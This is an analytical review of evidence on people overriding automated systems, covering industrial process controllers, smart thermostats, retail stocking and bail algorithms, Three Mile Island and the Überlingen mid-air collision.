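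Rice, a vice president at Control Station, concedes that a credible link between loop performance and financial results has been missing for decades. He presents the company's new score as a step towards one. The score multiplies the shares of time a controller spends in its normal mode, away from its limits and close to its setpoint. In *New process metric points way through a haze of KPIs* (Control Global, 2025), he and a co-author say that plant performance improves as scores rise, but they show no data.

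Shook recommends a more direct method, comparing the process with the optimiser in service and out of service. The hours out of service are often not typical, which makes the comparison less convincing. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* mentions operators who put loops in manual to handle large disturbances, such as when ethylene plants swap cracking heaters or switch dryers. Manual operation will look bad even if the operator does as well as the controller would have, because he worked the harder hours.

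A correlation between manual mode and poor output in plant records doesn't establish that manual mode caused the poor output. A correlation in such records can even run opposite to the true effect. In a distillation column, returning more of the condensed liquid to the top (the reflux) makes the top product purer. Yet in one set of plant data discussed in *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), more reflux went with lower purity, because both the operators and the controller raised the reflux whenever purity dropped.

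### Cause or symptom

Operators may lose the gain from automation by switching off a controller that works, or they may switch off a controller because a valve sticks or the tuning is poor, in which case the gain was already lost. These problems need different remedies. If faults cause the overrides, a few controllers should account for most of them, and operators should start using those controllers again after repairs, without being persuaded. If operators are the cause, they should also override controllers that work, and output should worsen when they do.

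At many plants, overrides are concentrated in a few controllers. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress and Enables Safer and More Reliable Plant Operations* describes a German chemical plant where each operator switched controllers between automatic and manual about 65 times a day. The average at comparable plants was around 40, and the best quarter had 10 or fewer. A handful of controllers and measurements accounted for between a quarter and a third of all interventions. Engineers retuned the controls and found that the capacity of the plant's air coolers depended on the outdoor temperature, which they then included in a control loop. The plant now runs more steadily and the operators report less stress. But Yokogawa, which sold the service, doesn't report how often operators switched modes afterward, so the size of the effect on overrides is unknown.

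A smaller case is stronger evidence because it comes close to a controlled comparison. Kennedy's *How Cargill Achieves Sustainable Process Optimization* reports that monitoring software at the food company Cargill flagged one of several very similar level controllers because operators changed its level more often than those of the others. Engineers found that someone had programmed it differently, and correcting the program solved the problem. The operators' general attitude to automation can't explain why they adjusted this controller more than the others.

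The timing of overrides is less reliable evidence. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an automated plant where operators switched to manual on the night shift unless management was present, which sounds like reluctance. *Ethylene plant uses best practices to improve controller performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports a similar pattern for an optimiser at Nova Chemicals in Alberta. The optimiser ran all day on only two days of the month and for about a third of the day on five others, probably while engineers were there. But nearly all the basic controllers it relied on were performing badly. One took 7 minutes to recover from a disturbance when it should have taken 1.5, mainly because of a sticking valve. The operators may have had good reason to leave the optimiser off when no engineer was there to help.

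Equipment faults of this sort are common. Desborough and Miller attribute about a third of the poor and fair controllers in the Honeywell survey to valve problems. In one plant they describe, an environmental team would tighten the packing on leaky valves. Weeks later, an operator would complain that a loop was sluggish and oscillating, and the control engineer would have the packing loosened again. An optimiser can also perform badly without any mechanical fault. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* describes how ore and equipment change until the controller's model no longer fits the plant. Operators then notice the controller behaving oddly and switch it off.

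Plants that repaired their controllers and then measured the results provide better evidence. In one Eastman process area, engineers repaired or replaced hardware on about 40 of roughly 400 active controllers. Paulonis and Cox report that over the following year or so, control-related off-grade production fell by 53% and the standard deviation of the product's main specification fell by 38%. These are large improvements, and Eastman wasn't selling anything. But the paper has no comparison area and no account of how utilisation changed. Some of the benefit may have come from operators leaving the repaired loops in automatic, and some from valves working better in loops that had been in automatic all along.

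Control Station (2017) comes closest to measuring the whole chain from override to cost. Its software sorted a plant's 176 control loops by time in normal mode and found a group that was always in manual. After a few hours of tuning, those loops went into full automatic. Staff then lowered setpoints by an average of 5°F, and the plant used about 1% less natural gas, saving just over $50,000 a year. If this account is right, the operators had avoided automatic mode because the loops were badly tuned, and were willing to use it once it worked. However, this is a vendor's account of one success, and the saving came from the new setpoints as well as the change of mode.

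Operators are sometimes right to leave an optimiser off until a fault is repaired. At BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, temperatures in a hydrocracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, had begun to oscillate. The optimiser that maximised the unit's feed could not run safely, so the refinery lost throughput. According to Desborough and Miller, engineers found four badly tuned controllers, updated a few of the optimiser's models and revised some temperature limits. Throughput rose when they turned the optimiser on. The published record covers only two weeks, but the earlier loss should not be blamed on operators who had declined to run the optimiser.

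Some evidence suggests that operators also override controllers that work. Cargill's policy was to run all controllers in automatic. Engineers would get a plant running that way and later find some of its controllers back in manual, with the gains lost. After Cargill introduced monitoring and made plants answerable for the results, its controllers spent more than 95% of the time in normal mode, according to the vendor. That suggests habit and a lack of supervision had played a part. But the same programme also found faults and retuned controllers, so the improvement wasn't all due to accountability.

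*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI control system from Liveline Technologies used in car-parts plants. The system trains several control policies for each product against a simulation of the process, then deploys the one with the best score. A penalty for choosing settings that differ from the operators' own makes up half the weight in the score. The company removed this penalty at one plant for six months to try to isolate the operators' preferences. Operators overrode 23% of the policies deployed in that period, although all had passed the tests for accuracy and process stability.

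Gu and colleagues conclude that operators will not accept a policy on accuracy alone, and they are probably right. But the trial involved only 15 policies, so the 23% is three or four of them, and the paper doesn't say whether output was better or worse during the overrides. The operators may have noticed something that the tests missed. The penalty could also limit the gain, because a policy that stays close to what operators already do has less room to improve on it.

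On the whole, the plant evidence supports the symptom explanation better. In several cases engineers found a specific fault, and in a few the automation came back into use after they fixed it. The other explanation rests mostly on anecdotes and Gu and colleagues' small trial. But most of the cases on both sides come from companies that sell diagnosis and repair, and a vendor has little reason to publish a case where operators stayed in manual after it fixed the valve.

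### Trust, confidence and lost skill

Operators can usually explain why they take over. Nash reports that they tend to do so when critical or dangerous loops are running near a limit, and after large changes in production rate. Nash also reports that many say they feel safer when they are in control. Shook adds that operators quickly adjust or shut off an optimiser that pushes towards limits they find illogical or don't understand.

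In a series of experiments, several of them on a simulated pasteurisation plant, the psychologists Neville Moray, John Lee and Bonnie Muir let people run parts of the process automatically or by hand. Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when their self-confidence was higher. Their earlier choices and individual leanings also mattered.

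This means that two operators with the same opinion of a controller may treat it differently because one thinks he can do better himself. It also suggests how a loop can stay in manual after the original fault is fixed. When a valve starts to stick, the operator trusts the controller less and reasonably switches to manual. Someone then repairs the valve, but the operator never finds out that the controller works again because the loop is still in manual. Dhaliwal often hears that advanced process control (APC) "does not work" or that operators can do a better job, and finds such views hard to change once they take hold at a plant.

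An operator's confidence in his manual skill can also be out of date. Bainbridge argues that manual skill deteriorates when people don't use it, especially the ability to judge how far and when to move a control. Studies she cites found that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may now control it like a novice. If he takes over and the process starts to oscillate, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged an adjustment, and correcting his mistakes adds to his workload.

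The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have that time. He may not even have seen the problem developing, because the system compensated for a fault until it no longer could. And since operators usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual when they are likely to have less.

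Her "ironies" follow from this. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave those same people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most investment in training. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) applies her argument to chemical plants, where people still have to diagnose new or combined faults themselves.

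If Bainbridge is right, the loss from an hour of takeover grows as utilisation rises, because operators get less practice. A plant that goes from 80% to 98% in automatic has fewer takeovers, but operators may handle each one less well. One of her remedies is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. A quarter of an hour in an eight-hour shift would reduce utilisation by about three percentage points, so the practice could be worth the loss. Where that is impractical, she recommends practice on a simulator. If a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, she would let the automation do it rather than depend on a rapid takeover.

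In her paper, Bainbridge argues from earlier studies. She did not measure how quickly operators lose their skill or how much production a plant loses when an operator takes over badly. The plant surveys don't fill this gap, because they record how long a controller was in manual, not how well the operator did in its place.

### Missing comparisons and safety outcomes

A proper test would separate the choice of mode from the condition of the plant. Engineers could switch an optimiser on and off on a random schedule, except in emergencies, and compare the results. To measure the effect of repairs, they could fix a randomly chosen half of the faulty loops first, then compare utilisation and output with those not yet repaired. Researchers have run a field trial on household thermostats, but none of the repair cases above had a comparison group. Eastman measured output but not utilisation, and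 Yokogawa counted mode changes only before the repairs.

The evidence on safety has an even larger gap. Gu and colleagues attribute no safety incidents to their AI controllers, but they don't say whether an override ever prevented one. The count of hours in manual doesn't distinguish an operator who takes over a failing pressure controller in time to avoid a shutdown from one who dislikes the controller. Accident investigators have examined bypassed safety interlocks in detail, but they seldom investigate an ordinary takeover that prevents an accident. The utilisation figures can therefore suggest how much production is lost to overrides, but not how much harm overrides have prevented.

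## Field studies of people who may override an algorithm

Plant records show what operators did, but seldom what would have happened if they had left the automation alone. Outside industry, economists have come closer to finding out by running trials in homes, shops and government offices, and by using the random assignment of court cases to judges. These studies usually measure the overall result well, but it is often much harder to tell how much of it comes from overrides, as the best-known thermostat trials show.

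### Householders and the missing energy savings

A smart thermostat follows a temperature schedule that the household programs, and anyone at home can override the schedule at the wall or from a phone. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022), a working paper revised in November 2024, reports two trials of such thermostats in California. All 1,385 households had volunteered. A random half were offered a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept the thermostat they had. Smart meters recorded electricity use hourly and gas use daily, producing more than 16 million electricity readings over 18 months.

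Installers fitted the thermostat in only 73% of the homes that were offered it, because some households declined and some installations failed. Brandon and colleagues compared all the households that got the offer with all those that didn't, since the ones that had the thermostat installed may have been keener to save energy. They then divided the difference by 0.73 to estimate the saving in homes that had the device. If the offer had cut electricity use by an average of 0.73%, the estimated saving in those homes would be 1%.

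Engineering estimates for these homes predicted savings of 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. Energy providers use such estimates to justify their spending on efficiency programmes. Manufacturers advertised much larger savings, of up to 23% on heating and cooling costs.

| | Predicted change | Measured change | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | about −3.9% to +3.7% |
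| Gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | about −2.2% to +5.6% |

Neither measured change differs significantly from zero. The gas result is good evidence against the prediction, since the predicted saving of 4.0% lies well outside the range. The electricity result is much less informative. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate rules out the predicted saving of 1.3%, but that figure lies well inside the range implied by their standard errors.

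They also looked for savings at particular hours, temperatures and electricity prices, and found few. The main exception was that homes with the thermostat used 4.0% less electricity on the 18 days when the utility asked customers to cut back. Alerts from the grid operator had no such effect. With so many subgroups, a few significant results would turn up by chance.

The thermostats' logs cover 372 households over the first seven months. Almost all the households programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The average scheduled setting was about 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling, more frugal than the 68°F and 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. The schedules were therefore not to blame for the missing savings, but households overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

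Brandon and colleagues conclude that this behaviour explains why the savings did not appear. They divided the households in one of the trials by how they used the thermostat. Those that programmed more temperature changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less, which is roughly what manufacturers advertise. On this reading, the engineers wrongly assumed that everybody behaves like the most diligent users.

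The comparison is suggestive but not causal, as the paper notes. Households were offered thermostats at random, but they chose how to use them. Those who programmed a detailed schedule might have cut their heating anyway. The control group includes both diligent and careless households, so comparing it with only the diligent thermostat owners could attribute savings to the device that came from their diligence.

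This kind of sorting seems to have happened. Households with no usage logs, which include all those that never had the thermostat installed, used about 12% more gas than the control group. An uninstalled thermostat can't raise gas use, so at least part of that gap probably reflects differences between the households themselves.

The evidence on overrides in particular is even weaker. When Brandon and colleagues divided households by how often they overrode the schedule, those with few overrides did not use significantly less gas than the control group. Only the tenth of households that overrode it most stood out, using about 32% more gas. For electricity, neither way of dividing the households showed the predicted savings.

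The engineers may also have overestimated the possible saving. Their simplest models compare a well-programmed smart thermostat with an old one that holds the same temperature all day. But many households turn their old thermostats down at night or when they go out, so they may already have been making part of the predicted saving. The trials can't separate this explanation from overriding, because every household with the new thermostat was free to override it. Separating the two would take a trial in which some households could override and others couldn't, and few people would accept that restriction in their own homes.

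Whether these overrides were mistakes is also debatable. A householder who turns up the heat because he is cold is acting on information the thermostat doesn't have, but he is using it to get warm rather than to save gas.

### Automation that people mostly leave alone

A later trial in Ontario found large savings from a thermostat feature that people were just as free to override. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,133 homes that already had smart thermostats made by Ecobee. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at busy times of day. In August 2019, Ecobee invited 1,319 randomly chosen households from the study to turn on a feature that responds to these prices. It cools the house a little before the price rises, then lets it get up to 4°F warmer than the household's setting while electricity is expensive.

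In homes that activated the feature, the air conditioner ran for 7.3 fewer minutes an hour during the most expensive period, from 11 am to 5 pm. This was an 88% reduction from the control group's average of about 8 minutes. Blonz and colleagues estimate that the feature saved each household between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day. They measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting, counting it only when a motion sensor detected somebody at home. The feature widened this gap by about 0.2°F on average. Nearly all the discomfort fell on the third of households that were usually at home in the daytime. The other two-thirds saved about as much energy with no measurable loss of comfort.

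People could override the feature by turning the temperature down. More than three-quarters of the households did so at some point during the expensive hours, but on only about 5% of summer days. While an override was in force, the saving fell from 7.3 minutes an hour to 0.8, although the second figure is very imprecise. By the utilisation formula, overrides this rare can't reduce the total saving much. Even if every override wiped out the whole day's saving, about 95% would remain, or slightly less because people override more often on hot days, when there is more to save.

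The 5% figure understates how often people intervened. Blonz and colleagues counted an override only if the thermostat was not already on "hold" at 10 am. A hold keeps the temperature at a manually chosen level, usually until the next scheduled change but sometimes indefinitely. Before the trial began, the thermostats were on hold about a third of the time. Some of those households had in effect bypassed their schedule, and the count leaves them out. The measured energy saving includes everything people did in response to the feature, so it doesn't have this problem. Of the roughly 1,150 households that enrolled, only 7% later turned the feature down to the setting that disables it, and another 100 households had chosen that setting at the start.

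The contrast with California may have several causes. Households that pay more for electricity in the afternoon have a reason to put up with some warmth, but the trials also differed in other ways. The Californian trial compared new thermostats with old ones, while the Canadian trial compared having a feature with not having it, among people who had owned a smart thermostat for at least a year. Only 367 of the 1,319 invited households activated the feature, partly because many did not enter their electricity tariff details, and those 367 may have been unusually willing to leave it alone. People also seldom had a reason to override the feature, because it moved the temperature by only a few degrees for a few hours, often in an empty house.

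### Merchants and products without a history

The thermostat results are hard to interpret because a household may be happy to pay for comfort. Shops are a better test because profit should be the goal of both the merchant and the algorithm.

A retailer of car replacement parts used a data-driven tool to decide what to stock, but let its merchants override the tool in case they knew something that wasn't in its data. The retailer ran a field experiment to measure how this discretion affected its profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

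That average combines two opposite effects. The overrides increased profit on products whose sales were still growing and reduced it on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a mature part has years of sales data, which an algorithm can weigh more consistently than a person can. A newer part has little data, but a merchant may have heard from suppliers or customers how well it is likely to sell.

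FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes an automotive parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, of which an average store can hold about 25,000. An algorithm recommends the stock for thousands of locations, and a handful of managers may override it. They are unlikely to have private information about more than a small share of the combinations of part and store. If they override much more widely than that, most of their overrides will rest on no extra knowledge.

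*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, supports this explanation. Managers there improved on the forecasts when the model had little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides could also make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were badly designed. An override may therefore reflect a manager's knowledge of the product or someone else's wishes for the forecast.

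Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, also overrode a system that recommended price cuts for clearance sales. Over seven sales campaigns, they followed the system more closely when it forecast that a product would sell out before the sale ended, which suggests that they were watching stock more than revenue. Changes that drew their attention to revenue increased both adherence and revenue. Some of their overrides therefore seem to have come from their focus on stock rather than from special knowledge of the clothes.

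George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) recommends, based on the car-parts experiment, asking merchants for their knowledge earlier. They would choose which products to carry, and the algorithm would use their choices to allocate stock among the shops. The merchants would make far fewer decisions and have more time to talk to suppliers and look for new products, which is how they get the information that makes them useful. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so its benefit is a conjecture.

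### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Overrides are harder to evaluate in court, because a judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. At a bail hearing in the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. It then recommends release, with or without conditions, or detention. The judge sees the scores and makes the decision.

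By law, the judges in this city may consider only those two risks, which the paper calls pretrial misconduct. This makes a bad decision easier to define than in sentencing, where judges also weigh punishment and deterrence.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky. Strictness is a matter of values, so Angelova and colleagues set it aside by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 70 of every 100 defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been had she released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. Her overrides improved on the algorithm if her own choices led to less misconduct than that.

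The selective labels problem arises again here, because she jailed some of those 70 people and nobody can observe what they would have done if they had been free. If judges tend to jail the people who seem most dangerous in court, released defendants are safer than jailed ones with the same score. Assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike then makes the algorithm look better than it is.

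Angelova and colleagues get around the problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges release many more people than others. In an example with invented numbers, among defendants whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release them, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Both sets of judges face the same mix of defendants, so the difference comes from the additional people the lenient judges release. Extending the line to a judge who releases the whole group, as the algorithm would, gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14%. Repeating the calculation with other score cut-offs provides a suitable comparison for every judge, whatever her release rate.

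This method assumes that the line holds beyond the most lenient real judge. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with differently shaped curves, and with a version that stops at the most lenient judge and puts upper and lower bounds on the remaining defendants. Without random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

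With it, they estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and the other 10% do better. On average, the overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the judges' existing release rates, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges override no better than chance. In the terms of the earlier model, their override precision is too low to justify the overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, put the number of judges in the study at 62, so only about six of them do better than the algorithm.

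### What set the better judges apart

The better judges are similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also override the algorithm about as often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so a court that monitored only override rates could not identify them.

To find out what did differ, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict each group of judges' decisions from the facts available to the original one. Its predictions imitate the judges but leave out anything else they noticed or felt in court. The better judges made more accurate decisions than their imitation, so the additional information they used helped them. The other judges did worse than their imitation because the additional information they used mostly added noise.

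Some of that noise is identifiable. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors, which are strongly predictive and which the court's pretrial officers note in their reports, for instance when a defendant seems to threaten the community. They also reacted strongly to other defendants' cases. After hearing one in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, but misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

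In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to require money for release. The better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, and were much more likely to require treatment or counselling as a condition of release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on behaviour suggestive, which seems right for such a small group.

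The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as accepting more missed court dates to prevent violent crime. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violence. They were also similar among defendants of the same race, age or severity of charge. These checks exclude the most likely alternative goals, but a judge with some other goal could still look less skilled than she is.

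The result also depends on the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial of another risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them about 70% of the time but made no fewer errors than judges who did not see them. One analysis found that the tool misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

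Reducing overrides doesn't necessarily improve decisions, even in a court with a better algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more closely seems to have achieved little.

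### People who caught what the system missed

The best-known field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a time, the system calculated some of the scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that workers had been less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

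The workers could compare the score with the details of the call and the family's history, so they could notice when it did not fit. The fault also let the researchers avoid the problem of selective labels, because they could identify the wrong scores by redoing the calculation, without knowing what later happened to the children. But even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate of risk. The study therefore shows that people in a real workplace can detect a faulty tool, but not whether they would improve on one that works.

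Peru's national environmental enforcement agency removed human judgement from one decision altogether. Its legal analysts handle cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules, and a case lapses if it takes too long. Managers normally assign the cases, but in 2023 the agency built an algorithm to do this instead. It used each case's complexity, deadline and expected working time, and gave the analysts similar workloads. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,405 cases, in which 56 randomly chosen analysts got their cases from the algorithm and 39 got them from managers.

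By the end of the year, the analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjustment for differences between the cases and between the analysts, the gap is 5 percentage points. The evidence for this gap is not strong, because randomly reshuffling the analysts between the groups produces one this large about 7% of the time. With fewer adjustments, the estimate falls to 4.3 points and is no longer even marginally significant. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the managers' analysts don't seem to have finished more cases by doing worse work.

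Managers appear to have done better because they gave complex cases to analysts who could handle them. In their group, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the shortfall in the algorithm's group came from complex cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León argue that managers knew from daily contact who wrote well, who knew a given industry and who was reliable under pressure, none of which was in the agency's data.

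Better design might have reduced the algorithm's disadvantage, however. It drew up its lists in June, before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not have matched cases to those people's abilities. It also didn't use the analysts' years of legal experience, which the agency had on file. The managers may have made unusually good choices because they had fewer analysts than usual to think about, with the algorithm handling the rest.

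The experiment compared managers with an algorithm they could not correct, so it didn't directly measure the effect of overrides. If managers had been able to change the algorithm's lists, they might have moved the complex cases to experienced analysts and left everything else alone, or they might have undone the whole allocation. In a second part of the experiment, the agency showed analysts the algorithm's suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases. This raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly where managers had assigned the cases. The algorithm seems to have been more useful as advice than as a replacement for the manager.

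### The information a useful override needs

Across these studies, overrides improve results when the person has relevant information that the system lacks. Merchants have such information about products with short sales records, and hotline workers have it when a caller's story doesn't match the score. A merchant who overrides the algorithm's stocking decision for an old, steady-selling part probably has no such information, and also loses the algorithm's consistency.

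Angelova and colleagues cite research from other fields that broadly agrees. Hiring managers who often override algorithmic recommendations end up with worse employees. When doctors depart from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, they usually have no measurable justification in how the patients respond to treatment. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more about their own cases.

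Every bail judge has information that the algorithm lacks, but only about one in ten uses it well enough to improve on the algorithm. The rest can't reliably tell what matters from what merely stands out. It is therefore risky to justify a right to override on the grounds that people have information that machines lack, because much of it is irrelevant and may be vivid enough to displace better evidence.

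The person must also use the information to pursue the same goal that others will use to judge the result. The householder who turns up the heat is usually right that he is cold, and his override looks like a failure only because the trial measured energy use. Similarly, a manager who changes a forecast to please a colleague may know what he is doing.

A person's advantage over the algorithm also may not last. As a growing product builds up a sales record, the algorithm may after a few years know more about it than the merchant does. The Peruvian agency could add analysts' experience to its algorithm, which would leave managers with an advantage only in things that are hard to write down, such as who works well under pressure. Letting people override a system may therefore benefit an organisation at first but lose it money later, even if those people remain just as skilled.

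## Accidents in which people overrode, or could not override, a safety system

Merchants and judges override automated systems often enough for researchers to average the results. But a safety system may intervene only once in several years, and a single override can then decide whether there is an accident. Most of the evidence on such overrides comes from official investigations, which reconstruct a few cases in great detail. The main exception is aviation, where radar records show how pilots respond to collision warnings.

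### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but the fuel was still giving off about 6% as much heat as before the shutdown and needed cooling. A relief valve opened as designed to let off excess pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

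According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the control panel light for this valve showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed that it had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water, and that level was high and rising. They had been trained not to let the tank fill up, because pressure then becomes hard to control, so within a few minutes they cut the flow to under 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the tank. The rising level seemed to confirm that the reactor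 had plenty of water, although the fuel was about to be left dry.

The core suffered severe damage, although very little radioactive iodine escaped. The Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not cut back the emergency cooling.

*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) blames the control room's interface for the accident, and a light showing the valve's true position would surely have helped. The paper also blames a design philosophy that sidelined human control. That explanation fits the accident less well, because the operators had full control of the emergency pumps and the damage came from how they used that control.

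The operators had other evidence of a leak. The temperature in the valve's drain pipe reached 285°F, and one of their procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the temperature was usually close to 200°F because of a small leak, so they attributed the high reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms had also gone off, and the printer that logged them was running over an hour behind.

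Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had already made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they turned off the emergency cooling pumps. The plant was at only 9% power and they isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. A member of that crew writes in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that they turned the pumps off because "we were told to do it that way". Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same action at full power could damage the fuel and urged that operators get clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

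For this reason the Commission did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the cooling on, but it also found poor training and confusing procedures. One official at the nuclear regulator told the inquiry that the prevailing mindset was "that the operator was a force for good". On that view, a safety analysis that ignored the operators was cautious, because they could only improve matters.

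### Überlingen and coordinated advice

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and projects their flight paths and its own aircraft's forward in straight lines. If another aircraft is getting close, the crew hears a traffic alert. If a collision looks possible, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their current climb or descent.

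To choose a direction, TCAS calculates the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks whichever leaves the larger vertical gap. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first. If it chooses to descend, it sends the other aircraft the message "Do Not Descend", and the other system must choose an upward manoeuvre. A pilot who does the opposite of his advisory therefore moves in the same direction as the aircraft he is trying to avoid.

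On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling the traffic while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

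| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
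| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably have missed each other even if the Tupolev's crew had ignored both TCAS and the controller and stayed level, because the Boeing, at the descent rate TCAS first produced, would have been roughly 700 feet lower when their paths crossed. The controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

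The rules were little help to the Tupolev crew. BFU found that the international regulations on TCAS, and the national and company instructions based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that American rules put TCAS ahead of the controller, but international rules at the time did not address conflicts between the two. He also describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier, in almost identical circumstances, between two aircraft carrying a total of 677 people. Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

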